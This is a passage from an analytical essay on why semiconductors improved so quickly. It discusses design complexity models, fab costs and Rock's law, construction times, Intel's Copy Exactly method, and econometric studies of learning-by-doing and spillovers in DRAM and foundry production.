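Batteries, capacitors and light bulbs are small and mass-produced, yet they improved much more slowly than processors. MRI and CT scanners are large, expensive machines that hospitals buy one at a time, but they improved as fast as processors or faster. Some of their progress probably came from chips, since scanners need computers to construct their images.

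LEDs and incandescent bulbs are both small, mass-produced sources of light, but LEDs, which are semiconductor devices, improved about eight times as fast.

The measures in this table differ, so small gaps between the figures mean little. Transistors per die, for instance, can rise because the die gets bigger, and the measure leaves out cost. The MRI figure rests on only six data points.

A defender of Wright's law could also point out that these are rates per year. Suppose light bulb output has grown by 3% a year for a long time. Cumulative output then takes about 23 years to double, and even with a learning rate of 20%, the cost would fall by only about 1% a year. Slow progress in old products is therefore compatible with Wright's law, though not with the simpler idea that a product will improve quickly because it is small and made in the millions.

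Analog and power chips allow a closer comparison, because fabs print them on wafers by methods similar to those used for digital chips. Analog chips process continuously varying signals, such as sound and radio waves, and power chips control the electricity in devices such as chargers and motors. They are as small as many digital chips, so a wafer can hold as many of them.

Moore predicted in 1965 that integration would change analog circuits, which he called linear, less radically than digital ones. Analog circuits often need capacitors and inductors, which store energy in a volume, so engineers can't shrink these parts much without losing capacity the circuit needs.

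Power chips face a similar limit. Dennard scaling works only if the voltage falls along with the dimensions, but a transistor in a charger may have to block several hundred volts, and its designer can't lower that voltage. At the same voltage, thinning the silicon layer strengthens the electric field across it until the silicon breaks down. Manufacturers have made progress partly by switching to materials that withstand stronger fields, such as silicon carbide.

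Triulzi and Magee have no separate series for analog or power chips, so this comparison is based on physics rather than measured rates of improvement. It suggests that digital chips have improved so fast largely because they only have to distinguish a one from a zero, which a very small transistor can do as well as a large one.

### How a product with billions of parts can improve quickly

A digital chip also has many parts. Wilson and colleagues link fewer parts to faster innovation, and by that standard a chip with 80 billion transistors should hardly improve.

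McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, suggest a way to resolve this difficulty. In their model, a technology has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a manufacturing process. Changing one component affects d components, including the one changed. At each attempt, an engineer picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every other component it affects. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

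With d = 1, each component changes alone. As it gets cheaper, a random change is less likely to improve it further. Halving its cost also halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed. With d = 3, a change succeeds only if three new costs add up to less than before, and halving the cost cuts the chance of success to about an eighth. After many attempts, this leads to a power law like Wright's:

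cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ and d are both 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. With γ still at 1 and d at 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only 21%, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. If d is 6, halving the cost takes 64 times as many.

The exponent does not depend on the number of components. A technology with more components takes longer to reach the power law, but after that, each doubling of attempts cuts its cost by the same percentage as it would with fewer components.

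In real designs, some components affect more of their neighbours than others do, and the slowest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole design improves. In a device with three components, for example, engineers might be able to change A or B without affecting anything else, while changing C also affects A and B. A and B soon become cheap, C accounts for more and more of the cost, and in the long run the whole device improves as slowly as if d were 3. If engineers redesign C so that it no longer affects the others, d falls to 1 and the device improves much faster, even though it still has three components.

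*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) gives reasons to think that d is low in digital chip design. Designers build a chip from a few types of already tested element, and each type behaves almost the same wherever they put it. A logic element draws hardly any power from the one that controls it, and small voltage errors don't matter, since a circuit can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as zero. Designers can't treat parts that carry a lot of power as independent. A turbine and a propeller have to match, and a jet engine's rotor will destroy itself unless its makers balance it to within about 0.01%.

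Whitney compared the work that went into designs of the time. About 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into full production in three years, or 900 person-years of work. An airliner with 3 million parts might take 5,000 people five years, almost 28 times as much. A car with only 10,000 parts took at least 3,000 person-years.

Whitney also noted that if designers pack too many hot components together, heat from one affects the next, and the designers can no longer treat them as independent. The end of Dennard scaling made this harder to avoid, so d may have risen even in digital chips.

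Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested whether technologies improve more slowly when their parts interact more. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted uses of six words that often signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the improvement rate, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation in that rate.

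CT scanners had the lowest count of all, and MRI scanners were also near the bottom, which fits their rapid progress. But the parts of a CT scanner seem unlikely to interact less than those of a battery, so the count may partly reflect how people in different fields write patents.

The model also measures experience, as the number of attempts at improvement. McNerney and colleagues note that researchers usually substitute cumulative production because attempts are hard to observe, but that investment, research spending or time might also serve. A wafer with 63 identical dies would count as at most one attempt, and only if engineers had changed something since the previous wafer.

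Even so, the low value of d applies mainly to the chip's design. The manufacturing steps can affect one another strongly. When making their transistors, Dennard and colleagues fired doping atoms into the silicon and then heated the wafer to as much as 1,000°C. The heat had to repair the damage from the implantation without spreading the atoms too far, so changing the temperature might also have required changing the implantation. A modern process has thousands of steps in which such conflicts can arise. When Whitney asked people in the industry what made chips difficult to design, they usually answered by explaining how difficult chips were to manufacture.

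## The factory as the unit of learning

If chips are difficult mainly because they are hard to manufacture, the factory may be a better unit of learning than the chip. But if we count factories, chipmaking is a technology built in large, expensive units, and its fast improvement is again a puzzle.

People call a factory lumpy for several reasons, which do not always occur together. The factory may have a high total cost, which limits how many a company can build. It may be indivisible, so its owner can't start with a small part and correct mistakes before paying for the rest. Or it may have a one-off design, so its builders learn little that they can use in the next one. A fab has a high total cost, but it is less clear whether it is also indivisible and one-off.

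### What a $22.6 billion fab consists of

TSMC's proposed fab in Brazos County, Texas, would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment, most of which TSMC has budgeted for 2030, according to Downing. Construction would start in 2027, WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) reports, and the fab would begin making chips at 2nm or a more advanced node in 2031. TSMC has not committed to the project. It wants a property tax break first and could expand in Arizona instead. The Texas comptroller has backed the application, and the local school district has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026).

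Tools make up 62% of this budget. The usual share is over 80%, according to *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, an article by the fab builder Exyte. Location may explain the gap. Tools cost about the same everywhere, but construction costs about twice as much in the US as in Taiwan, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Exyte's Blaschitz. If a fab in Taiwan needs $20 of construction for every $80 of tools, the same fab in the US needs $40, and the share of tools falls to 67%.

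Blaschitz said that a large fab can hold 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to pipes and other utilities. If the Texas fab has about that many tools, they will cost $7 million each on average, though the most advanced lithography machines cost far more. Many tools in a fab are copies of one another, and their suppliers sell the same models to other chipmakers. A company can therefore buy and install much of a fab's equipment in stages.

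A fab still has a minimum size. It needs at least one tool of every type, because a wafer can't skip a step. The tools also work at different speeds. Suppose one type can process 5,000 wafers a month and another only 3,000. A fab with one of each makes 3,000 wafers a month, and the faster tool stands idle 40% of the time. A fab with three of the faster tools and five of the slower ones makes 15,000 and keeps every tool busy. A real fab has to balance many more types, so it has to be much larger to avoid wasting much capacity.

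Beyond that size, a company can expand in smaller steps. The Chip Insider's *Megafabs* (2008), a commentary on the chip industry, notes that chipmakers can add tools in empty cleanroom space because small enclosures called mini-environments keep the air around the wafers clean.

Building a whole new fab is a much larger step. The proposed Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla, SpaceX and xAI want to build in Grimes County, Texas, would have up to four phases and cost between $55 billion and $119 billion. SpaceX's *Project Description* states that each phase could make chips independently and would contain the same types of buildings and equipment. After finishing one phase, the companies would decide whether to build the next. They would spend about $23.8 billion on the second phase in one of the site's two school districts. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reports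 that an unidentified manufacturer has proposed two fabs in Sherman, Texas, for $45 billion, or $22.5 billion each.

A fab is thus divisible for a company that already has one with spare room, and close to indivisible for everyone else. Building in phases, as Flyvbjerg recommends, also lets a company stop before it has spent everything. It helps engineers learn only if they can use what happened in one phase to change the next.

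A fab's high total cost is less forbidding when spread over its output. A $22.6 billion fab that started 20,000 wafers a month for ten years would start 2.4 million in all, so each wafer would have to cover about $9,400 of the original investment. With 63 large AI dies per wafer and a yield of 60%, that comes to about $250 per working die, before interest and the cost of upgrading the tools. It is hard to find enough orders to keep the fab full for ten years. Foundries combine orders from many chip designers to do this, as Conversable Economist notes, but TSMC's capital spending is still typically 30 to 50% of its revenue.

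### Rock's law and the capital cost of a transistor

Rock's law describes only the cost of a fab, and the output of fabs has grown too. Suppose a fab costs C and makes N transistors a year. If the cost of a new fab doubles every four years and its transistor output doubles every two, a fab built t years later has:

capital cost per transistor = (C × 2^(t/4)) / (N × 2^(t/2)) = (C/N) × 2^(−t/4)

The capital cost per transistor therefore halves every four years. After eight years, a new fab costs four times as much but makes 16 times as many transistors, so the capital cost per transistor is a quarter of what it was.

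The calculation assumes that Moore's law applies to the whole fab, but some of the growth in transistors per chip came from larger dies. If density and die area each rise by a factor of 1.4 in two years, the number of transistors per chip doubles, but fewer chips fit on each wafer. The fab's transistor output then rises only 1.4-fold in two years and takes four years to double. Output therefore grows only as fast as the cost of the fab, and the capital cost per transistor does not fall.

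The calculation also assumes that old and new fabs process the same number of wafers, have the same yields and stay in use equally long. It leaves out wages, materials, electricity and interest.

Rock's law also needs checking. In 1995 Moore said that fabs costing more than $2 billion were under construction. If that cost had doubled every four years, a new fab would now cost over $400 billion. The Texas fab's $22.6 billion is about 11 times $2 billion, which implies a doubling roughly every nine years. *Benchmarking Time and Cost of Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities* (2005) still gives $2.0 billion as the cost of a fully equipped fab, and measuring from 2005 instead of 1995 shortens the doubling time to six years.

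These estimates are rough because they compare fabs of different capacities in different places and ignore inflation. Both suggest that fab costs have grown more slowly since the 1990s than Rock's law predicts. Assuming transistor output doubled every two years, the capital cost per transistor halved about every three years if fab costs doubled every six years, or about every 2.6 years if they doubled every nine.

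### Two learning rates with opposite signs

The same arithmetic makes it hard to measure a learning rate for fabs. Suppose a company builds four fabs at $5 billion each, then four more at $10 billion each. The newer fabs process the same number of wafers as the older ones but put four times as many transistors on each wafer.

For fabs, the natural equivalent of cost per megawatt is the cost per transistor of annual output. If each early fab counts as one unit of capacity, each later fab counts as four. Cumulative capacity rises from 4 units to 20, or about 2.3 doublings, while the cost per unit falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. These figures give a conventional learning rate of about 26%.

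The descaled rate counts fabs instead and removes any savings from making each one larger. If a fab's size is the number of wafers it processes, all eight fabs are the same size, so there are no such savings to remove. The number of fabs has doubled and so has the cost of each, which gives a learning rate of −100%.

An analyst could object that a fab's size should mean its transistor output, as a power station's size means its output in megawatts. By that measure, the later fabs are four times larger than the early ones. Engineers who design chemical plants often assume that cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, which implies that the later fabs would have cost 2.3 times as much without any learning. They cost only twice as much, so the descaled learning rate is 13%. With an exponent of 0.4, they would have cost 1.7 times as much without learning, and the rate becomes −15%.

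Neither exponent was derived from transistor density, and it is doubtful that either applies to it. A bigger power station is a physically larger object, whereas denser transistors come from a better process in a fab that may be no larger. If analysts treat density as size and adjust for it, they remove most of what chipmakers have achieved, but if they don't, they credit the builders of fabs with the work of the engineers who shrank the transistors. To isolate what people learn from building fabs, analysts would have to compare the cost or time of building the same fab twice.

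### Whether experience makes fabs quicker to build

Construction times come closer to that comparison, and some evidence suggests that they shorten with practice. *Learning, knowledge transfer, and technology implementation performance* (Salomon and Martin, 2008) examines how long companies took to build memory-chip plants and bring them into full operation. Projects tended to take less time when the company, or the industry as a whole, had more experience. They took longer when a company built abroad or used frontier technology.

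A leading chipmaker gains experience with each new fab, which should shorten construction. But it also tends to equip each one for a newer and more difficult process, which should lengthen it. Its construction times could therefore stay the same for decades even if its builders kept learning. Salomon and Martin also found that companies whose rivals had better technology built faster, up to a point, so some of the differences between projects probably reflect urgency.

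A broader dataset covers about 635 fabs that companies built around the world between 1990 and 2020. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. TrendForce lists the regional averages:

| Region | Days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
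| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Experience alone doesn't determine construction speed. The US average rose from 675 days in the 1990s and 2000s to 918 in the 2010s, an increase of 36%, despite builders' earlier experience. VerWey attributes much of the increase to regulation and recommends reforming it. Builders may also have lost practice as more of the industry moved to Asia, and fabs became more complicated. The averages don't show how much each cause contributed. In Taiwan, where companies kept building, the average in the 2010s was 642 days, only slightly below the average for the whole period. Builders there may have learned just enough to offset the greater complexity of newer fabs.

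Fab builders stress experience. In his talk, Blaschitz said that going from permitting and design to the start of wafer production takes 38 months in the US and 34 in Europe, and described a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20. TechSpot reports that he credited Taiwan's lead mainly to experience.

The Taiwanese fab in this example belonged to an American company, which suggests that local contractors and suppliers had more of the useful experience than the owner did. This is only one case, and Blaschitz did not name the company, but TSMC's difficulties in the US suggest the same. TSMC has built more leading-edge fabs than almost any other company, yet in 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. In the end, the fab started volume production in late 2024. In December 2022, TSMC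 announced that it had begun building a second Arizona fab, with production planned for 2026. It now plans to start volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to Supply Chain Dive.

TSMC scheduled groundbreaking for a fifth phase in Arizona for 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). If local experience matters most, the later phases should go faster than the first two, although they will probably also use newer processes.

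Some construction delays have little to do with the builders' skill. Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed completion of the first one to 2030, saying it wanted to match its spending to demand. In a dataset like VerWey's, such a delay would look like a decline in Americans' skill at construction.

The industry once hoped to learn to build fabs much faster than it has. According to *Global Delivery of Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, a project in 1997 was supposed to take 23 months to the start of its first wafer, and the target for 2006 was 13 months. Exyte's current average for Taiwan, which it considers the world's benchmark, is 19 months from permitting and design to handover. The starting and finishing points may differ, but the best builders seem to have saved months at most over a quarter of a century, while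 the cost of a transistor fell many times over. Learning to build fabs can therefore explain very little of the progress in chips.

### Copy Exactly

A company can also apply what it learns from running one fab to the next, and Intel changed how it did this in the 1990s. Until then, its engineers had treated moving a process to another factory as a chance to improve it. They might buy newer equipment, switch suppliers or adapt the process to the way that factory already worked.

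This caused problems as processes became more complex. At the 1.0-micron generation, Intel's first production fab roughly matched the yields of the development line. Engineers at the second and third fabs made many changes, and special teams then needed several months to bring yields up. By then the first fab had moved further ahead. Each factory in effect went through the same learning curve by itself. At the next generation, 0.8 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new fab's start-up by three months, and its yields took about a year to catch up.

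For the 0.5-micron generation, Intel introduced a method called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. The rule covered even the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. Details this small could matter; the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had once had a catastrophic effect.

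Engineers then checked the match at several levels. They compared the inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, and the results of each step, such as film thickness. They also compared small test structures and, finally, the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find out why. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because this might upset something nobody was measuring.

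Copying also makes faults easier to trace. If a new fab differs from the old one in 20 ways, engineers have 20 possible causes to check, and 190 pairs if the fault occurs only when two differences combine. When Intel's engineers found a subtle flaw in the metal lines on their 0.5-micron chips, the fabs were so similar that only two variables looked suspicious. The engineers ran an experiment on test wafers and within a week had identified the cause, a typing error made when entering a recipe into a machine.

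The two new 0.5-micron fabs had the same yields as the development line, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, Intel's new fabs routinely matched existing yields, starting with the first wafers they processed to check the line.

Intel reported these results itself, and it compared successive generations of technology rather than fabs that did and did not use the method at the same time. Its engineers also had more experience by the later generations. But the catch-up time fell from about a year to almost nothing within a few generations, even as the processes became more complex, and ordinary experience seems unlikely to explain that.

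Copy Exactly is strong evidence against the idea that every fab has a one-off design, and it also changes what a new fab contributes to learning. Intel normally introduced each approved improvement at all its sites within a week, so three fabs worked much like one fab with three times as many wafers and engineers. Intel aimed to keep yields the same when the new fabs opened, whereas a forecaster who counts factories would expect yields to improve as the number of fabs rose from one to three. Any later improvement came from engineers at one site trying something different and passing it on.

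For the same reason, Intel did not use the method while developing a process, when engineers need to try many different things.

### Very large fabs and very small ones

If three copied fabs work much like one large fab, a chipmaker might prefer to build the large one. Many companies had done so by 2008, when the largest fabs could start 80,000 wafers a month or more. The Chip Insider argued that most of the reasons were managerial and that simple economies of scale were not enough to explain the trend.

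A very large fab helps engineers learn. They come across yield problems sooner and have more colleagues to help solve them. They also don't have to persuade engineers at another site, who may distrust ideas that are not their own, to adopt a solution. Suppose a fault ruins one wafer in a thousand. It will ruin about 20 wafers a month in a fab that starts 20,000, and about 100 in one that starts 100,000, so engineers at the larger fab have more evidence when they look for a pattern. The extra wafers also let engineers run more trials side by side. But each wafer may still take three months to get through the fab, and a trial that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it.

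Larger fabs can also keep production steadier. Most fabs become less efficient when they use more than about 93% of their capacity, according to the Chip Insider. In a fab that can process 100,000 wafers a month, the remaining 7% is 7,000 wafers, enough for a sizeable extra order. Breakdowns also disrupt a larger fab less, because losing one of 25 tools of the same type cuts capacity for that step by 4%, while losing one of five cuts it by 20%.

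The Chip Insider conceded that some of these benefits would be very hard to measure, so its case rests on judgement about how fabs work. It also saw a serious risk in concentrating so much capacity in one region. It estimated that a natural disaster or pandemic could remove 60 to 80% of the supply for companies that design chips but own no fabs.

The companies behind Terafab make a more ambitious claim about the benefits of size. They want to design chips, make masks, process wafers and package the finished dies on a single campus, which they expect to shorten production times and let them revise designs more often. TSMC's Texas plan also includes a mask shop inside the fab, according to Downing. Terafab has begun making prototypes elsewhere in Texas but has yet to show that a full-scale plant can work this way.

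Researchers in Japan have tried the opposite approach. The Minimal Fab project, which began at AIST, a national research institute, set out to build a production line for about 500 million yen, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a large fab at the time. Its machines are about 30 centimetres wide and process one 12.5 mm wafer at a time. The wafers travel between machines in sealed containers, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. The lithography machine draws patterns directly onto the wafer without a mask, so it is practical to make a single chip or to change the design after each one.

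Such a line could let engineers run far more experiments. Companies now sell the machines, and researchers have used them to make working transistors, simple circuits and sensors. But the features on these chips are typically around a micrometre wide or larger, a scale that the leading chipmakers left behind more than 30 years ago. Much of what engineers learn at that scale would be of little use at 2nm, where different materials, transistor shapes and sources of defects matter. Even with finer features, the line couldn't make a large AI chip, because its wafers have an area of about 123 mm² and a single large AI die needs 800 mm².

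## What production data show about where chipmakers learn

Copy Exactly worked because Intel made its engineers follow it, but one company's method can't show how much chipmakers usually learn from other fabs, from rivals or from their own older products. Economists have tried to measure this with production data. They start from Wright's law and estimate how much each source's output counts as experience. Companies learn separately if their costs fall only when they make more chips themselves, while the industry learns as a whole if rivals' output lowers those costs just as much.

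### Memory chips, 1974–1992

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. DRAM suits this kind of study because chips of the same generation are nearly interchangeable across makers and sell at about the same price. The data cover seven generations, from chips that stored about 4,000 bits (4K) to those that stored about 16 million (16M). Dataquest, a market research company, supplied each generation's average quarterly price and the shipments of 32 companies.

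Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices. In their model, each company decides how many chips to make, knowing that extra output will lower the market price. A company with a market share of s then produces up to the point where:

marginal cost = price × (1 − s/1.8)

The 1.8 is the assumed percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If a chip sells for $10, the implied cost is $9.44 for a company with a tenth of the market and $7.22 for a company with half of it. This cost is net of the future savings the company expects from the experience of making one more chip. A company may therefore sensibly sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make.

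Irwin and Klenow then assumed that cost follows Wright's law, with experience defined as:

experience = own output + d × (output of other domestic companies) + f × (output of foreign companies)

All three outputs are cumulative. A weight of 0 means a company learns nothing from other companies' chips, and a weight of 1 means it learns as much from them as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for d and 0.32 for f, so a company learned about as much from one chip of its own as from three made by other companies, at home or abroad.

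Rivals still contributed most of a company's experience because there were so many of them. If a company has made 10 million chips and its rivals 90 million, a weight of 0.3 means the rivals' output adds 27 million chips to its experience, nearly three times what its own output adds.

The learning rate averaged 20%. It was no higher for Japanese companies, though many Americans had attributed their success in memory chips to faster learning. The industry usually quoted 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that number through two US government reports to a 1974 article in Business Week and an investment bank's newsletter, whose data ended in 1975.

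The three-to-one ratio is less certain than the learning rate. To estimate the weights precisely, Irwin and Klenow had to simplify how expected future savings affect costs. They note that if the simplification is wrong, companies will appear to learn more from one another than they do.

Costs inferred from prices can also mislead. After a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to reduce output. In Irwin and Klenow's estimates, the effect of this pressure appears as a rise of about 25% in Japanese companies' costs of making 64K and 256K chips, although the agreement had not made their fabs less efficient.

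The shipment data cover whole companies, so they cannot show whether knowledge moved between one company's plants. Irwin and Klenow quote conflicting accounts of this. IBM engineers reported in 1982 that a yield improvement at one of their plants quickly reached the others, while a 1988 study of Japanese chipmakers concluded that such gains were only partly transferable.

### Whether experience survives a new generation

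To test whether experience with one generation of DRAM chips helps a company make the next, Irwin and Klenow added output of the previous generation to the company's experience, with a separate weight. The older output made a substantial difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. They point out that seven companies without DRAM experience successfully entered the market with the 64K generation, while five experienced ones left.

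Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Gruber agreed that companies learn mainly from their own output and to some extent from rivals at home and abroad, but found that learning usually carried over from one generation of chips to the next. This could explain why Intel led the EPROM market for several generations.

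Part of the disagreement may be due to EPROMs and DRAMs being different products. But Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, also found carry-over in DRAMs, using data from the same supplier as Irwin and Klenow, extended to 1996. Each doubling of a company's output of 256K chips cut their cost by 20.9%, and each doubling of its earlier output of 64K chips cut the cost of its 256K chips by a further 12.7%. Irwin and Klenow had estimated the carry-over between these two generations at zero.

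Much of this conflict probably comes from how the two studies combine experience with old and new chips. Irwin and Klenow add the two into one total, while Siebert gives each kind of chip its own learning curve and multiplies the effects.

Suppose a company has made 100 million 64K chips, and each adds a tenth as much experience as a 256K chip. If all experience is added into a single total, the company starts 256K production with the equivalent of 10 million chips and has 11 million after making its first million. A rival that has made twice as many 64K chips has 21 million at the same point, and its costs are about 20% lower. Once each has made 100 million 256K chips, the totals are 110 million and 120 million, and the rival's costs are only 3% lower. With Siebert's separate curves, the rival's costs are 12.7% lower throughout.

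Experience with the old chip may give companies an advantage that fades. If so, Irwin and Klenow could detect it only in the first few quarters of a new chip's life, for which they had little data, while Siebert's method would spread it over the chip's whole life. The two studies may therefore be describing a similar head start.

Siebert's 12.7% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates also depend heavily on the model. The 20.9% figure comes from a model in which a company's 64K and 256K chips compete for the same customers. A company that sells both has a reason to limit its output of each, and if a model ignores this, the lower output can look like evidence that the company gains little from experience. When Siebert left the competition out, the estimated learning rate dropped to 11.7%. Yet Siebert (2002), in *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the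 life cycle*, had found that accounting for such competition lowered the estimated learning rate for DRAMs. That model assumed that experience with older chips did not lower the cost of newer ones.

Cabral and Leiblein (2001) studied which companies adopted a new manufacturing process, rather than inferring costs. Companies that had produced chips with the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt the next one, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference. Siebert's 2010 estimates also showed no carry-over beyond one generation. If experience stops helping this quickly, a forecast that counts every chip a company has ever made will overstate how prepared it is for its next process.

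### Foundry wafers, 2004–2019

The learning rate of around 22% from Goldberg and colleagues is for foundries, a different part of the industry. The data come from a quarterly survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade body, of companies without fabs about the wafers they buy. The 17,089 responses give the price, the number of wafers, the country of the foundry and technical details such as line width. They cover about a fifth of the wafers such companies bought worldwide.

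Goldberg and colleagues also had to infer costs from prices, after estimating how strongly buyers react to price and how much foundries value future savings. Leaving out random error, their cost equation is:

cost = supplier effect × technology effect × quarter effect × quality^β × wages^κ × H^γ

A technology is a combination of line width and wafer size, so it roughly corresponds to a process node. The supplier effect captures lasting differences between suppliers, such as a constant subsidy. The technology effect allows some nodes to be permanently more expensive than others, and the quarter effect captures changes that reach everyone at once, such as the world price of materials. Quality is an index based on the number of masks and layers. H is experience, measured in cumulative wafers:

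H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other suppliers' output of this technology

The exponent γ determines the learning rate, while α and μ are weights like those in Irwin and Klenow's study. Goldberg and colleagues estimated the equation three times, with a broader definition of experience each time:

| Output that counts as experience | γ | Learning rate | 95% interval |
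|---|---|---|---|
| One technology at one supplier | −0.066 | 4.49% | 3.6–5.4% |
| All the supplier's technologies | −0.191 | 12.42% | 6.3–18.1% |
| The above, plus the same technology at suppliers abroad | −0.364 | 22.32% | 16.4–27.9% |

With γ rounded to −0.36, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.36), or 22.1%, and the unrounded −0.364 gives 22.3%.

The prices of 90 nm wafers help explain why the estimate rises so much. Taiwan and Japan began making these wafers early, at high prices that soon fell steeply. China entered later at a much lower price, which then declined slowly. If suppliers learn only from their own output, China's slow price decline suggests that it learned very little. But if they also learn from others, China started with much of the experience that Taiwan and Japan had built up, and its own first wafers added little to it. Goldberg and colleagues use these low entry prices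 to measure learning across borders.

The three rates in the table can't be compared directly because they refer to doublings of different things, so they don't show that foundries learn five times faster once we count all their sources of knowledge. Suppose a late entrant's own output grows from 10,000 to 320,000 wafers, while its experience from other sources stays equivalent to 300,000. Its own output has doubled five times, and five doublings at 4.49% cut costs by about 21%. Its total experience has doubled once, from 310,000 to 620,000, which at 22.32% cuts costs by 22%.

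For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't apply the 22% rate to one company's output alone. In the broadest version of the model, a wafer the supplier makes on another node counts as 0.18 of a wafer (α), and one made abroad on the same node counts as 0.14 (μ). If a supplier has made 100,000 wafers on a node and 300,000 on other nodes, and suppliers abroad have made 700,000 on the same node, its experience is 100,000 + 54,000 + 98,000, or 252,000 wafers. If it makes another 100,000 wafers on that node and nothing else changes, its experience rises to 352,000 and its costs fall by 11.5%. They fall by 22% only if its total output on other nodes and the total made abroad also double.

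Goldberg and colleagues considered other reasons why China might have entered at low prices. Their equation accounts for wages and constant subsidies. They cannot rule out temporary subsidies for new production, but suppliers in other late-entering countries also started at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan did. The estimated learning rate stays between 22.1% and 22.9% under different assumptions about how foundries compete.

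The source of this cross-border learning is less clear. Foundries may hire one another's engineers or license technology, and a chip designer that buys from two foundries may pass on to the second what it learned at the first. Lithography machines and other equipment may also have improved. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may therefore include general learning as well as learning by doing. A late entrant could have low costs because its suppliers sold better tools, even if it knew nothing about how earlier foundries solved their problems.

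### What wafer prices leave out

Wafer prices leave out much of the gain from raising yields. Suppose a foundry sells wafers with 63 large dies on each for $10,000. If the yield rises from 40% to 80%, the cost of a working die falls from about $400 to $200, but the price of the wafer may stay the same. If it does, data on wafer prices will show no learning. Contracts can require a minimum yield, so a foundry bears some of the cost of very poor yields. Above that minimum, higher yields give the buyer more working dies for the same money.

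Irwin and Klenow used the prices of finished chips, which do reflect yields. Their 20% average therefore measures something different from the 22% for wafers, and the similarity between the two numbers is weaker confirmation than it seems. The two studies also have no products in common, because Goldberg and colleagues excluded memory chips. Their data don't include the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves, either.

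The survey names only the country of each foundry, and Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single supplier. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, which supplied 56% of the wafers, because TSMC dominates there. For other countries, it could misidentify the source of learning. If two companies in the same country learn from each other, the model counts this as one supplier learning from its own output. It also counts knowledge that a company passes between its own fabs in different countries as learning from a foreign supplier.

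The data also cannot separate learning within a fab from learning across the company. TSMC's engineers may have learned mostly at individual fabs, or they may have shared each improvement across all of them, as Intel's did under Copy Exactly. Either way, the data would show one Taiwanese supplier with growing output and falling prices. These studies can therefore estimate how much companies or countries learn from one another and how much experience carries over to a new technology, but they cannot test whether the factory is the unit of learning.

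### Why learning within a node does not produce Moore's law

The curves in these studies show how costs fall after a particular chip or process goes into production, but Moore's law depends on replacing that process with one that fits more transistors on a chip.

Yield improvements within a chip generation eventually run out. According to Irwin and Klenow, as much as 90% of the output of a new chip can be defective, and the share can drop below 10% with experience. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% divides the cost of a working chip by nine, the same reduction as about ten doublings of cumulative output at a learning rate of 20%. After that, even a perfect yield would cut the cost by only another 10%.

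A new node then starts the process again. In the following example, each node doubles the number of transistors per wafer and costs 40% more per wafer at launch. Experience then reduces its wafer cost by 40% over its life.

| Node | Wafer cost at launch | Wafer cost after learning | Transistors per wafer (first node = 1) | Cost per transistor at launch (first node = 100) | Cost per transistor after learning |
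|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $6,000 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Second | $14,000 | $8,400 | 2 | 70 | 42 |
| Third | $19,600 | $11,760 | 4 | 49 | 29 |

The cost per transistor falls by 30% from one node to the next, both at launch and after learning. If engineers learned nothing during the life of a node, the cost would still fall by 30% each time, from 100 to 70 to 49. Learning lowers the cost at every node, but in this example the long-run rate of decline depends only on how quickly density rises compared with the launch cost of a wafer.

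Goldberg and colleagues' estimates leave out these gains from density. They measure cost per wafer, so a wafer with twice as many transistors doesn't count as cheaper. The technology effect also absorbs lasting cost differences between nodes.

The learning rate is also far too low to explain Moore's law if experience is measured by the number of chips made. If cost falls 22% with each doubling of cumulative output, a ten-million-fold fall takes about 65 doublings. Starting from a single chip, that would require 37 billion billion chips, whereas the industry shipped 1.15 trillion in 2021. Counting transistors instead would allow many more doublings, but rising density distorts that measure of experience.

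Experience could still affect the pace of Moore's law indirectly. If some of it carries over, the next node can start with better yields. It might also help engineers develop that node sooner. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that the effect on yields is weak, and none of these studies measures the effect on development time.

### Whether volume causes the progress

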